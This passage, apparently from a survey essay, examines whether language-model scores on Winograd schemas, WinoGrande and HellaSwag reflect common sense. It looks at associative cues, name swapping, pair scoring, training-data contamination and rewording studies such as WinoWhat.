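| Test | Guessing | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
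| Global PIQA, English | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

Correcting the language in PIQA did not make the question text more necessary, but the difference between the two versions means little because Global PIQA's English part has only 100 questions. WinoGrande is the only test on which the model fell to chance without the question. This is a strength of the format, because a name like "Robert" or "Samuel" alone contains no clue to the answer. The same check found language errors in 39 percent of WinoGrande's sentences. Gemma's score of 58.9 percent with the question is surprisingly low. *WinoWhat*, which pairs WinoGrande sentences with reworded versions, lists 83.7 percent for the larger Gemma 2, and differences in how the testers presented the question may explain part of the gap.

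### Which tests developers still report

Developers have kept using both tests. Chizhov and colleagues found HellaSwag in the technical reports for GPT-4, Qwen 2.5, and the smaller open models Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, both from 2025. HellaSwag was also part of the first version of a widely used leaderboard for open models on the website Hugging Face. *WinoWhat* lists published WinoGrande scores for GPT-4, Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Pythia.

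The tests are still useful for small models. Llama 2's WinoGrande score rose from 69.2 percent with 7 billion parameters to 80.2 percent with 70 billion, so the test ranks the versions in the expected order. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag can also help developers rank models, alongside other tests, but they advise against using a HellaSwag score to choose a model for its common sense. They also don't think deleting the faulty questions would fix the test, because most of the questions based on video captions would go and the rest would mainly test how well a model can continue a how-to article.

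## Cues inside the questions and scoring that hides them

While Sakaguchi and colleagues built a new test, other researchers looked for exploitable patterns in WSC273. They labelled suspicious sentences, swapped the names, hid parts of the text and changed how they counted correct answers.

### Sentences that word association can answer

In 2018, Trichelair and colleagues counted the schemas that break the rule against association. They showed three annotators only the clause containing the pronoun and the two candidates. In one sentence, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the clause is about getting "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not trees, so the clause alone is enough to choose the roof. A sentence counted as associative if all three annotators saw a strong link between the clause and one candidate but none with the other. Of the 273 sentences, 37 met this standard.

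The link can also be a whole phrase. In one schema, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. Kocijan and colleagues searched Google for phrases about moving out of a house, and got 481,000 results for an old house and two for a new one.

Programs that relied on language models did much better on the associative items:

| Program | 37 associative items | Other 236 |
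|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le, fourteen language models | 83.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, partial scoring | 91.9% | 65.7% |
| Emami and colleagues, web search and rules | 50.0% | 58.3% |

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, tested a program that used only how often words occur together. It did almost as well as their language models on the associative items and no better than chance on the rest, so the annotators' labels for which items were associative seem sound. People did slightly better on the non-associative items than on the associative ones.

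*A Surprisingly Robust Trick* attributes Trinh and Le's result largely to imperfections in WSC273, but associative items account for only about a third of the margin over chance. The fourteen models together got 174 of the 273 sentences right, 37.5 more than guessing would give on average. They got 31 of the 37 associative items right, 12.5 more than guessing would give. The other 25 extra correct answers came from the 236 sentences with no obvious association. The models got 143 of those right, which is more than three standard deviations above chance.

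Associative items matter even less to the 90.1 percent that RoBERTa scored after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. The model got 246 of 273 questions right. If those included all 37 associative items, excluding them leaves 209 right out of 236, or 88.6 percent. The annotators disagreed about another 42 sentences. If the model got all of those right too, excluding them leaves 167 out of 194, or 86.1 percent.

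Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Back to Square One* by retraining the same kind of model. It scored 89.7 percent on the whole set and 89.5 percent without the associative items.

### Swapping the candidates

Trichelair and colleagues' second test checks whether a program favors a particular name. In "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul. If the names trade places, "he" is George. A program that always picks "Paul" gets only one of the two versions right.

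The swap works for 131 of the 273 sentences. It fails where the candidates have different roles in the world, as in a schema about a man who has broken his ankles and walks with crutches. Besides accuracy, the researchers reported consistency, which is the share of sentences where the program's answer changes with the swap, as it should. The share answered correctly both times follows from their figures:

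right both times = (original accuracy + swapped accuracy + consistency − 1) / 2

| Program | Original order | Swapped | Consistency | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Fourteen language models | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 31% |
| GPT-2, 774 million, partial scoring | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 47% |
| Web search and rules | 58.8% | 58.8% | 90.1% | 54% |

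The swap results count against Trinh and Le's models more than the results on the associative items did. After the swap, the models' accuracy was within one standard deviation of chance, and they stuck with the same name more often than random guessing would. GPT-2's accuracy fell six points but stayed clearly above chance. Emami and colleagues' program ignores the names when it searches for evidence, so the swap affects it only when it finds none and has to guess.

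*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) includes a test called SwapNames. Without worked examples, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 66.1 percent on the ordinary questions and 64.8 percent on the SwapNames version. The difference is smaller than the 2.3-point margin reported for each score, though a score of 66 percent leaves little room for a drop.

A program can score high on consistency without understanding the sentence. One that always chose the first person mentioned would change its answer every time the candidates were swapped, and so score 100 percent. BERT has a similar preference. When Abdou and colleagues hid the special word, BERT favored the second candidate by 25 to 30 percent, even after they swapped the two.

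### Scoring both halves together

Pair scoring gives credit only when a program answers both sentences of a schema correctly, so it catches programs that favor a particular name or position. A random guesser gets both right a quarter of the time. A program that ignores the special word scores 50 percent on single sentences but zero on pairs. If a program is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of pairs right.

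Errors need not be independent, but accuracy on single sentences still limits the pair score. Each wrong answer spoils at most one pair, so if single-sentence accuracy is a, the pair score must lie between 2a − 1 and a. At 60 percent accuracy, the pair score can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, so we can learn a great deal from pair scoring. At 90 percent, the pair score can only be between 80 and 90 percent.

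Abdou and colleagues used pair scoring on the Winograd collection and found a large gap between single and pair scores for BERT and similar models. In one schema, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, because "she" always has good luck or always wears a red turban. BERT strongly favored Alice both times, though the second "she" is Jade. This was typical. The researchers compared the 15 percent of sentences where BERT favored the right answer most strongly with the 15 percent where it favored the wrong answer most strongly, and found that 50 to 60 percent of the schemas in the two groups were the same. BERT's confidence came from a preference for one of the nouns rather than from understanding the sentence.

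RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande did not behave this way, and its results on pairs were close to people's. In Elazar and colleagues' version of the experiment, it scored 89.7 percent on single sentences and 79.4 percent on pairs.

This ten-point drop is nearly all arithmetic, though Elazar and colleagues present it as evidence that the usual scoring is too lenient. The model made 28 errors on 272 sentences and got 108 of the 136 pairs right, so each error fell in a different pair. If errors were independent, only one or two pairs would be expected to have both answers wrong, which gives an expected pair score of about 80 percent. Pair scoring reveals BERT's habits, but it shows almost nothing new about a program that already scores 90 percent.

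The same model behaved differently on WinoGrande's development questions. It scored 78.3 percent on the full set but only 71.5 percent on the 568 sentences that still had their partners. It must therefore have scored about 84 percent on the sentences whose partners had been filtered out, so those were easier for this model. It got both sentences right in 58.5 percent of pairs, more than the 51 percent expected if its errors were independent. These figures imply that it got both right in 166 pairs, both wrong in 44 and one right in 74. In the 44 pairs, its answer changed with the special word but was wrong both times, unless the intended answers were themselves doubtful.

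### Hiding part of the sentence

Annotators can find only the associations that people notice, so Elazar and colleagues tested their fine-tuned RoBERTa on questions with essential text missing. One version deletes both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". In both versions, the model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The researchers reasoned that if the questions contained no cues, the model should do no better than chance.

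Each cell gives the score on single sentences, then on pairs:

| What RoBERTa reads | WSC273 | WSC273 without associative items | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7 / 79.4 | 89.5 / 79.1 | 71.5 / 58.5 |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7 / 40.4 | 58.1 / 34.4 | 53.1 / 31.1 |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9 / 33.9 | 59.9 / 25.0 | 53.1 / 22.3 |
| Random guessing | 50 / 25 | 50 / 25 | 50 / 25 |

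The expert-written schemas contain cues, including some that the annotators missed. WinoGrande, which was filtered to remove such cues, has fewer. When the model saw only the part of each sentence containing the pronoun, it answered 64.9 percent of single sentences in WSC273 correctly. That is 15 points above chance, compared with 40 points when it saw the full sentence. Cues of this kind could therefore explain a little over a third of the model's gain over chance.

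The version without candidates is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues expected people to be unable to answer it, but someone who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase can use common sense to make a good guess, because suitcases are for putting things in. The model may also have memorised a few famous schemas. The researchers suspected that it had memorised the trophy sentence, which it got right in both versions.

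An experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the case further. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa again, this time keeping its original method of filling in blanks. It scored the same 89.7 percent on single sentences, and 80.9 percent on pairs. But its pair scores on the incomplete sentences fell to 29.8 percent without the candidates and 22.3 percent with only the part containing the pronoun, which is about chance. A model can therefore reach about 90 percent on WSC273 without relying much on the cues these tests detect.

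### The same models without fine-tuning

Elazar and colleagues also wanted to know what models had learned before anyone fine-tuned them. They reversed the question. They put the correct candidate in place of the pronoun, hid the special word, and had the model choose between the two special words:

> The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___.

The model should give a higher probability to "large" here, and to "small" when the last noun is "the brown suitcase". This avoids comparing candidates with different numbers of tokens, though the researchers had to leave out schemas whose special word has more than one token.

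| Model | WSC273, single | WSC273, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, large | 61.4% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, large | 73.9% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT, largest version | 78.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 20.8% |

ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer, scored 57.6 percent on pairs. This is more than twice the chance rate, although the abstract of Elazar and colleagues' paper says that popular models perform randomly on this test. Without the associative items, ALBERT still scored 54.8 percent. Elazar and colleagues put more weight on WinoGrande because WSC273 contains so many cues. This is reasonable, but the tests that hid part of each question did not reveal enough cues to explain a pair score of 55 percent.

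The WinoGrande results aren't random either. Guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right, and RoBERTa got half that. Its two scores imply that it chose the same special word for both sentences in about 85 percent of pairs. A likely reason is that one word was more common or fitted the sentence better whichever noun came before it. Rare nouns cause a similar problem in full scoring.

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, distinguished a fixed preference for one answer from a failure to use the special word. They tested models on 200 pairs from SuperGLUE and WinoGrande without fine-tuning. Besides ordinary pair scoring, they used a weaker measure that gives credit if changing the special word shifts the model's preference in the right direction. Chance on this measure is 50 percent. Suppose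 a model favors Alice as the referent by nine to one when "she" has good luck and by four to one when "she" wears a red turban. It fails the pair because it picks Alice both times, but it passes the weaker measure because the turban lowers the odds for Alice.

RoBERTa passed 12.5 percent of pairs on the strict measure and 70 percent on the weaker one. The largest ALBERT model passed 31.5 and 81.5 percent, respectively. These models responded to the special word, but often too weakly to overcome their preference for one of the nouns.

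### How scores grow with fine-tuning

Elazar and colleagues concluded that models get most of their apparent common sense from fine-tuning. They doubted that fine-tuning could supply common sense in general, because there are too many everyday facts to fit in any training set. For example, one WSC273 schema depends on steel being strong, and a WinoGrande training sentence describes a steel property as harder than a wooden one, but learning that fact doesn't teach a model anything about styrofoam.

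To measure the effect, they fine-tuned three models on increasing numbers of WinoGrande sentences and scored them on pairs:

| Training sentences | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 16.6% | 17.2% |
| 500 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 32.4% |
| 2,000 | 22.3% | 16.4% | 53.3% |
| 6,000 | 23.7% | 38.9% | 52.2% |
| 10,000 | 31.9% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| 16,000 | 39.3% | 53.1% | 64.2% |

ALBERT improved slowly after the first few thousand training sentences. Elazar and colleagues took this as a sign that adding training data is an inefficient way to teach a model common sense. They also interpreted the learning curves as showing that the models had learned no common sense from pretraining.

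The second claim doesn't follow. All three models saw the same training sentences, but after 16,000 of them ALBERT was 25 points ahead of BERT, so the difference must come from the models' design or earlier training. ALBERT also rose from 17 to 53 percent after 2,000 sentences, which can hardly have contained the facts needed for a third of the test pairs. More likely, ALBERT already had some of the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning taught it to compare the candidates and discount its fixed preferences. Elazar and colleagues mention a similar explanation for ALBERT's early rise and leave it to future work.

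### Later models

Kocijan and colleagues accept much of this criticism but point out that it applies only to models fine-tuned on labelled examples, not to the later models that succeeded without such training. This is mostly right, although Elazar and colleagues did run one test without fine-tuning. Their largest models had a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. They called GPT-3's results "rather impressive", though they too noted that its training text contained schemas.

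Lenient scoring cannot explain GPT-3's 88.3 percent. GPT-3 got 32 sentences wrong. Even if each error was in a different pair, it got both sentences right in 104 of the 136 pairs, or 76 percent, which is close to the fine-tuned RoBERTa's score.

GPT-4 did worse than this on Yamakoshi and colleagues' 200 pairs, getting 51.0 percent right, or 67.3 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. *WinoWhat* lists a much higher score for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, 87.5 percent on single sentences, but that test included worked examples in the prompt and Yamakoshi and colleagues' did not. Their pairs also come from two collections, and the way researchers put the question can change a model's score considerably, as it did for GPT-3.

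Yamakoshi and colleagues report that people score 94.1 percent on pairs but only 87 percent on single sentences. A pair score can't be higher than the single-sentence score for the same answers, so the 94.1 percent must combine several people's answers in some way, and comparing it with a model's pair score needs care. Individuals who get 87 percent of single sentences right would score between 74 and 87 percent on pairs. GPT-4 with written reasoning scored 82 percent on single sentences, five points below people, and its pair score is almost exactly what it would be if its errors on the two sentences in each pair were independent.

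### Is the test too small?

Trichelair and colleagues' objection about lucky guessers rests on a short calculation. A single guesser has a 4.5 percent chance of getting more than 150 of the 273 questions right, or 55 percent. The chance that at least one of ten guessers does so is

1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁰ = 0.37.

The objection was a good one in 2018, when researchers published scores of this size as progress. Emami and colleagues' program got 156 right. One random guesser in a hundred would do as well, and the best of ten guessers would match it about one time in ten. Luck is not a serious explanation for Trinh and Le's 174, since a guesser would get that many only a few times in a million.

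Calculation supports the reply by Kocijan and colleagues that 100 sentences are enough to tell a guesser from a person. They estimate that a program with a true accuracy of 95 percent would have less than a one in 10³⁶ chance of scoring as low as 50 out of 100. A guesser would get 90 or more right less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

The test is large enough to show that models went from guessing to roughly human scores, but too small for fine comparisons near the top. On 273 questions, the score of a program with a true accuracy of 90 percent has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the five-question difference between RoBERTa and GPT-3 is weak evidence that one is better. Pair scoring leaves only 136 items and raises the standard deviation to about 3.4 points. In the associative group, a single answer changes the score by 2.7 points.

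### When removing a cue removes the whole score

Cues did account for the result on a test of arguments from the same period. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task that gives a program a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions. The program must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

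BERT's best run scored 77 percent, only three points below people without training. But in 64 percent of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", and choosing that one was right 61 percent of the time. There were other cues of this kind. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two assumptions, BERT still scored 71 percent at best.

"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" removed the cues by adding a second copy of each question with the claim negated. When the claim changes from "Google is not a harmful monopoly" to "Google is a harmful monopoly," the right assumption changes from "other search engines don't redirect to Google" to "all other search engines redirect to Google." Because the same two assumptions appear twice with opposite answers, any rule that looks only at them scores exactly 50 percent.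 The two halves of a Winograd schema provide the same protection. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent, and its median to 50.5.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That seems fair for the models they trained, although a model trained on questions full of cues may learn the cues even if it could have learned something better. No comparable check on Winograd schemas reduced the best models to chance. Fine-tuned RoBERTa's accuracy barely fell when Elazar and colleagues dropped the associative items, and it still got 79 percent of the pairs right.

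## Test sentences in the training text, and what rewording does to scores

A model can also do well on a published test because the questions were in its training text. Davis keeps the Winograd collection on his website at New York University. When Abdou and colleagues tested XLNet, they noticed that Common Crawl, the archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their training text, indexes a copy. Papers and quiz pages also quote individual schemas. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) found one page that invites readers to check whether they are "as intelligent as a human" and then prints the sentence about Paul's phone call to George.

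A copy of a test sentence in the training text usually gives a model little help, because it contains the same ambiguous pronoun. Suppose a model has memorised "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The test compares how likely "is too big" is after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase", and the memorised sentence gives no reason to prefer either. A similar sentence can be more useful if its pronoun is unambiguous. Emami and colleagues give the example "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy", where the pronoun's gender shows that the heavy person is the one who could not be lifted. An exact copy helps if the answer appears with it, for example in an article explaining that "it" refers to the trophy.

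### Overlap in the training text of GPT-2 and GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it said that it had not trained the model on data specific to any of the tests. Test sentences could still have been on the ordinary web pages in the training text, so OpenAI's researchers searched that text for any run of eight words from a schema, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Ten schemas matched, two of them by coincidence. Only one of the other eight appeared in a context that gave away the answer. If GPT-2 answered all eight correctly, leaving them out would lower its score from 70.7 to 69.8 percent.

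GPT-3's training text contained far more of the test. OpenAI had tried to remove test questions before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers instead compared the full score with the score on a "clean" subset, which left out every question that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the training text. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, this rule flagged 45 percent of the Winograd questions, and the score on the rest was 2.6 percent lower. The full score was 88.3 percent, so the clean score was about 86 percent.

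The clean subset has about 150 sentences, which gives its score a standard deviation of almost three points, so the drop could easily be chance. If the drop is real, GPT-3 scored about 91 percent on the flagged sentences, five or six points above the clean ones. The researchers read the matches and found 132 schemas in the training text, in a different format from the test's. 132 is slightly more than 45 percent of 273, so they probably counted the two figures differently.

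*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which applies the same procedure to another model, warns that the matching rule probably flags too many questions and that the clean questions may differ from the others in some unrelated way. For instance, the most often quoted schemas may also be the clearest, in which case a model would do better on them even if it had never read them.

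### Looking for similar sentences

A search for identical runs of words misses sentences like the one about Tom and Melissa. Emami and colleagues therefore looked for sentences that describe the same events. For the schema about the man and his son, "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy" had to appear in that order within ten words of each other. Other words from the schema were optional but raised the score. They calculated the score with BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents:

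score = Σ IDF(q) × f(q)(k + 1) / [f(q) + k(1 − b + bL)]

The sum runs over the words q in the query. IDF(q) is larger for rarer words, f(q) is how often q occurs in the training sentence, and L is that sentence's length relative to the average. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length affect the score. A sentence about a box that was too heavy to lift scored 26.5, and an exact copy of the schema scored 43.0.

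The researchers then split each test by whether the search had found anything. The number of test sentences in each group is in brackets.

| Model and test | Match found | No match |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, WSC273 | 79.2% (53) | 69.5% (220) |
| RoBERTa, WSC273 | 91.7% (252) | 85.7% (21) |
| BERT, WinoGrande development questions | 59.1% (220) | 53.7% (1,047) |
| RoBERTa, WinoGrande development questions | 55.8% (317) | 50.6% (950) |

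Both models did better on sentences with a match, and on DPR the difference was two or three points. Emami and colleagues report that the differences in this table are statistically significant, but their counts do not support this. A chi-squared test on the WSC273 figures gives p-values of about 0.16 for BERT and 0.36 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's group without a match has only 21 sentences, of which it got 18 right. A small effect is still plausible, because the difference is in the same direction in every comparison. BERT's two groups are both reasonably large, and leaving out every sentence with a match lowers its WSC273 score only from 71.4 to 69.5 percent.

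The search found matches for 92 percent of WSC273 in RoBERTa's training text and for 19 percent in BERT's. Much of the difference probably comes from fine-tuning this version of RoBERTa on WNLI, whose questions come largely from the same schemas. The search also covered those questions, which come with answers, so the argument that copies are ambiguous doesn't apply to them.

Even so, RoBERTa did no better on the closest matches. It was 2.6 points less accurate on the 236 sentences with a score above 35 than on the other 37. Emami and colleagues suggest that exact copies don't help because they leave the pronoun unresolved. But the difference amounts to only about one answer among the 37.

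### Training text chosen to resemble the test

To choose the documents for STORIES, Trinh and Le scored each one in Common Crawl for its resemblance to the test questions:

similarity = 0.1 F₁(1) + 0.2 F₁(2) + 0.3 F₁(3) + 0.4 F₁(4)

F₁(n) measures how well the document's sequences of n words match those in the questions. It is high only if much of the document appears in the questions and much of the questions appears in the document. An identical text would score 1, and the highest-ranked document in STORIES scored 0.083. So no document in the collection was mostly a copy of the test, but a long page that quoted a schema or two would also have scored low. Trinh and Le removed one very high-ranking document that contained some of their other pronoun questions. They did not report how many schemas remained.

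STORIES added only two points to their best score. Varied training text also helped more than text resembling the test, since ten models trained only on STORIES did worse than the same ten trained on a mixture of sources.

RoBERTa's developers later included STORIES in its training text. Unlike BERT, the RoBERTa model that scored 90.1 percent on WSC273 had therefore been trained on documents chosen to resemble the test. This may explain some of RoBERTa's advantage over BERT, but the published scores don't show how much.

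### Changing the sentences

Researchers can also reword the questions to see whether the score falls. If it does, the model may have memorised the original sentences, or it may be sensitive to wording that doesn't affect the meaning. The new sentences may also be harder or badly written, and testing people on them helps to check this. Rewording sentences that the model can't have memorised shows whether the score falls even without memorisation.

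To test both people and models, Abdou and colleagues made seven kinds of change to the 285 sentences of the Winograd collection, producing 1,760 altered sentences without changing the right answers. One original reads "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." In three of the altered versions, Sid and Mark become Lucy and Emma, another person joins each of them, or Sid explains his theory "diligently". The other four kinds of change altered the tense, replaced nouns with synonyms or names with other names, put the sentence in the passive voice, or added a relative clause.

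Besides accuracy, the researchers measured stability, the share of altered sentences for which the answer stayed the same. The human scores are based on the majority answers of three workers.

| | Original accuracy | Average change | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | −3.8 points | 94.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | −1.3 | 81.4% |
| XLNet | 64.6% | −2.8 | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | −5.2 | 79.3% |
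| BERT, fine-tuned by the Oxford team | 72.3% | −2.8 | 85.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4% | −1.1 | 95.2% |

Rewording lowered accuracy more for people than for most of the models, but accuracy doesn't fully measure its effect. BERT changed nearly a fifth of its answers, yet its accuracy hardly moved because it corrected almost as many errors as it introduced. When the researchers changed the gender of the names, the accuracy of RoBERTa without fine-tuning fell to 53.6 percent, close to chance.

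People scored almost four points lower on the altered sentences, but few of the sentences were too unclear to answer. Three linguistics graduate students went over the 99 that most of the workers had got wrong. They judged 10 to be ambiguous, and on 67 of the other 89, most of them chose the right answer. People changed their answers most often when a sentence was made passive or given a relative clause. Swapping in synonyms or other names of the same gender changed only about 4 percent of people's answers, but about 30 percent of the answers from each model without fine-tuning. How hard the sentences are for people therefore doesn't explain why these models changed so many answers, and sensitivity to phrasing is the better explanation.

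The fine-tuned RoBERTa's result is evidence against memorisation. If the model had memorised the answers to the published sentences, new names and plural nouns should have lowered its score by more than a point. The check is incomplete, because adding an adverb or changing the tense leaves most of a sentence intact. The model scored lowest on passive sentences, at 83.6 percent. Abdou and colleagues point out that only about 5 percent of its WinoGrande training sentences were passive, so its robustness may depend partly on which constructions it was trained on.

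### WinoWhat

In *WinoWhat*, Ine Gevers and colleagues at the University of Antwerp reworded WinoGrande's public validation questions so that the blank comes at the end. One question is about a cook who can buy pudding at a shop 15 minutes away or ready-made frosting at one 5 minutes away. The original ends with a blank followed by "was closer", and the new version ends with "the closer choice was the" and a blank.

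Five language models drafted the new sentences, and the researchers chose the best drafts and corrected 433 of them by hand. They also reworded 100 sentences from the Winograd collection and 100 WinoGrande test questions. WinoGrande's makers have never released the answers to its test questions, so the researchers worked them out themselves.

Every model did worse on the reworded validation questions. Each cell shows the score before and after rewording, in percent, and the last row averages the paper's individual scores.

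| Model | WinoGrande validation | WinoGrande test sample | Winograd sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 78 → 70 | 79 → 70 | 88 → 66 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74 → 68 | 73 → 64 | 86 → 58 |
| LLaMA 1, 65 billion | 77 → 67 | 79 → 69 | 91 → 68 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 63 → 52 | 61 → 60 | 79 → 49 |
| Average of 18 models | 68 → 58 | 68 → 59 | 82 → 58 |

Memorised copies can't explain most of the drop on WinoGrande. Scores fell almost as much on the test questions, whose answers were never public, as on the validation questions. The researchers also searched The Pile, the training text for the Pythia models, and found none of the validation questions in it. Yet the gap between original and reworded questions grew from one point for the smallest Pythia model to 11 for the largest. In RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA 1's training text, they found 22 validation questions,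 each quoted once in an academic paper. The LLaMA 1 models did not score significantly better on those 22, although that is too few questions to rule out a moderate effect.

The drop on the Winograd sample was much larger, about 24 points on average. Gevers and colleagues consider this consistent with memorisation, since these sentences have been on the web for years. There are two reasons to doubt that explanation in their results. First, RedPajama contains 58 percent of the Winograd sentences and The Pile about 30 percent, but the average drop was nearly the same for the LLaMA 1 models (25 points) and the Pythia models (24). Second, the average score after rewording was 58 or 59 percent on all three sets of questions, so the Winograd score may have fallen furthest only because it started highest.

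The drop is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the scoring method along with the wording. They used partial scoring on the original sentences, but the reworded ones end with the candidate, leaving no later words to rate, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. This favors common nouns and short names, as does full scoring, which lowered GPT-2's score on WSC273 by five or six points. The researchers think their new method measures pronoun resolution better, but acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from the rewording's. They plan a version of the sentences that allows the original scoring.

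Faulty sentences may also have contributed to the drop. Three annotators checked 100 of the new sentences for grammar and for the position of the blank, and all three accepted 85. One of the examples given to the models that drafted the sentences contains the phrase "because it would be too full, that" followed by the blank. The paper doesn't report human accuracy on the reworded questions. *WinoWhat* makes memorised copies an unlikely explanation for the drop on WinoGrande, but it doesn't show that the models reason less well than their original scores suggest.

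### New sentences and newer models

Researchers can avoid close copies of old test sentences by testing models on entirely new ones. Emami and colleagues built KnowRef-60K from 64,301 sentences in Reddit comments, a source outside the training text of BERT and RoBERTa. In one sentence, Gordon is a better baseball player than Joseph, "but no one gives him any credit." BERT scored 67.9 percent on the new test questions and RoBERTa scored 76.6 percent, which were 3.5 and 14.6 points below their scores on WSC273.

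Training on WNLI may have inflated RoBERTa's score on the original schemas, which would explain its larger drop. But the Reddit sentences also have more clauses and no matching second halves, and these differences could have contributed. Sakaguchi and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 90 percent on WSC273 after training on WinoGrande alone, so a model did not need WNLI to reach that score.

*WinoWhat* mentions several later collections of new or altered schemas. In 2024, Kaiqiao Han and colleagues changed the candidate answers so that word association favored the wrong one, and the models they tested did worse. This is evidence that the models still used word association, which a test that checked only for memorized text would not reveal.

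*WinoWhat* tested only open models released by 2024, which are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. GPT-4o and o1-preview helped write its sentences but were not tested. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that most of six models lost accuracy when the questions were reworded. The average drop was largest in law and ethics, at 20 points for the most indirect wording, and a web search had found the most copied questions in the categories that include those subjects. This suggests that memorised text contributed, but the result may not carry over to schemas. Xinyi Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that factual tasks are particularly prone to memorisation, and solving a schema does not depend on a fact that a model could look up.

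## What a correct answer shows about understanding

Cues and copied sentences explain part of the scores on Winograd schemas, but not most of what the best models achieved. Levesque and his co-designers thought a program would need common sense to score so well. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of those designers, Davis and Morgenstern, no longer believe this. They say the test had three goals: to be a task that clearly requires common sense and that people find easy, to be easy to mark, and to be an adequate measure of commonsense reasoning. They judge that it met the first two but not the third.

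### Two mistakes behind the test

Kocijan and colleagues describe two mistakes. One was to rely on a task too far removed from the ability it was meant to test. The other was to assume that a machine must do a task the same way people do.

People can be wrong about the method a task requires and still be right that a test measures the ability they care about, or the reverse. A pocket calculator multiplies without using the times tables, so anyone who thought multiplying required them would be wrong, but multiplication problems are still a good test of whether the calculator can multiply. In the reverse case, a program could resolve every Winograd schema the way people do, yet contain no information about subjects the schemas leave out. The belief about method would then be right, but the schemas would still be a poor proxy for common sense.

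The schemas test only part of commonsense reasoning. They involve physical, spatial and social reasoning, but only one requires reasoning about what someone else believes or knows. None raises an ethical problem, such as how to share scarce resources, and hardly any draw on crafts like knitting or on farm work. The collection is also a narrow test of pronouns, because the text always names the right answer. It excludes sentences like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where "they" refers to people the sentence doesn't name.

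Kocijan and colleagues concede it is possible, and perhaps likely, that a language model able to solve the published schemas would also solve schemas about the missing subjects. But the published schemas can't show that it would.

Easy marking also had a drawback. In 2013 Charlie Ortiz and others suggested that programs should have to explain their choices, but the designers decided against it because nobody had a clear way to mark an explanation. Kocijan and colleagues think this decision may have helped programs beat the test sooner. They add that if the test had required explanations, they would probably now be writing about how hard those were to mark.

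The lesson about method weakens part of the argument in "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge." The paper doubts that a model has made progress on common sense just because it has learned enough linguistic patterns to solve the trophy schema. But if a machine can resolve pronouns differently from people, it may also have common sense that works differently, so its reliance on patterns doesn't settle the matter. Narrow coverage and unreliability are better arguments for the paper's verdict. For unreliability, it cites nonsensical answers from the language models of the time, including GPT-3's failure on an example from 1972. Those answers may fairly count against GPT-3, but they don't show much about the models of 2026.

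### The case for counting the score

The opposing argument starts with models that had no training on schemas, such as GPT-3, which scored 88 percent on sentences that call for many kinds of knowledge. To measure this variety, Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020), in *WinoWhy*, asked people to give reasons for the right answers to all 273 questions in WSC273. They kept the 992 reasons that other workers found plausible and had them sorted by the kind of knowledge they used. Five categories covered 83 percent of the sorting decisions: the properties of things (ice is cold), other facts about things (cats have ears), events, positions and numbers. Larger models did better in every category, although questions about positions were the hardest for most of them. A trick that needed no knowledge would have to work in all these categories to explain the results.

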